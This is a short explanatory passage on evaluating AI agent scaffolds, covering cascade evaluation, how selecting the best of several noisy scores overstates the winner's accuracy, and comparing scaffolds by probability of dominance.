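Evaluating every scaffold many times would be impractical, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, a staged evaluation like AlphaEvolve's that gives extra rounds only to the leading scaffolds. With 50 scaffolds, running three rounds on each and ten more on the best ten takes 250 rounds in total. Running ten rounds on all 50 would take 500.

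Even if the second stage uses only fresh evaluations, the best of ten new scores still overstates the winner's accuracy by about 2 points under the same assumptions, so the winner needs another independent test before anyone reports its accuracy. For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 question evaluations and a 95% confidence interval.

They also propose comparing scaffolds by the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each alternative. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins 90% of the time.

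Independent sampling with both the cascade and this measure found a scaffold that did better on the test set than any scaffold chosen from three noisy evaluations. That scaffold performed about as well as a majority vote of ten, which needs no search.
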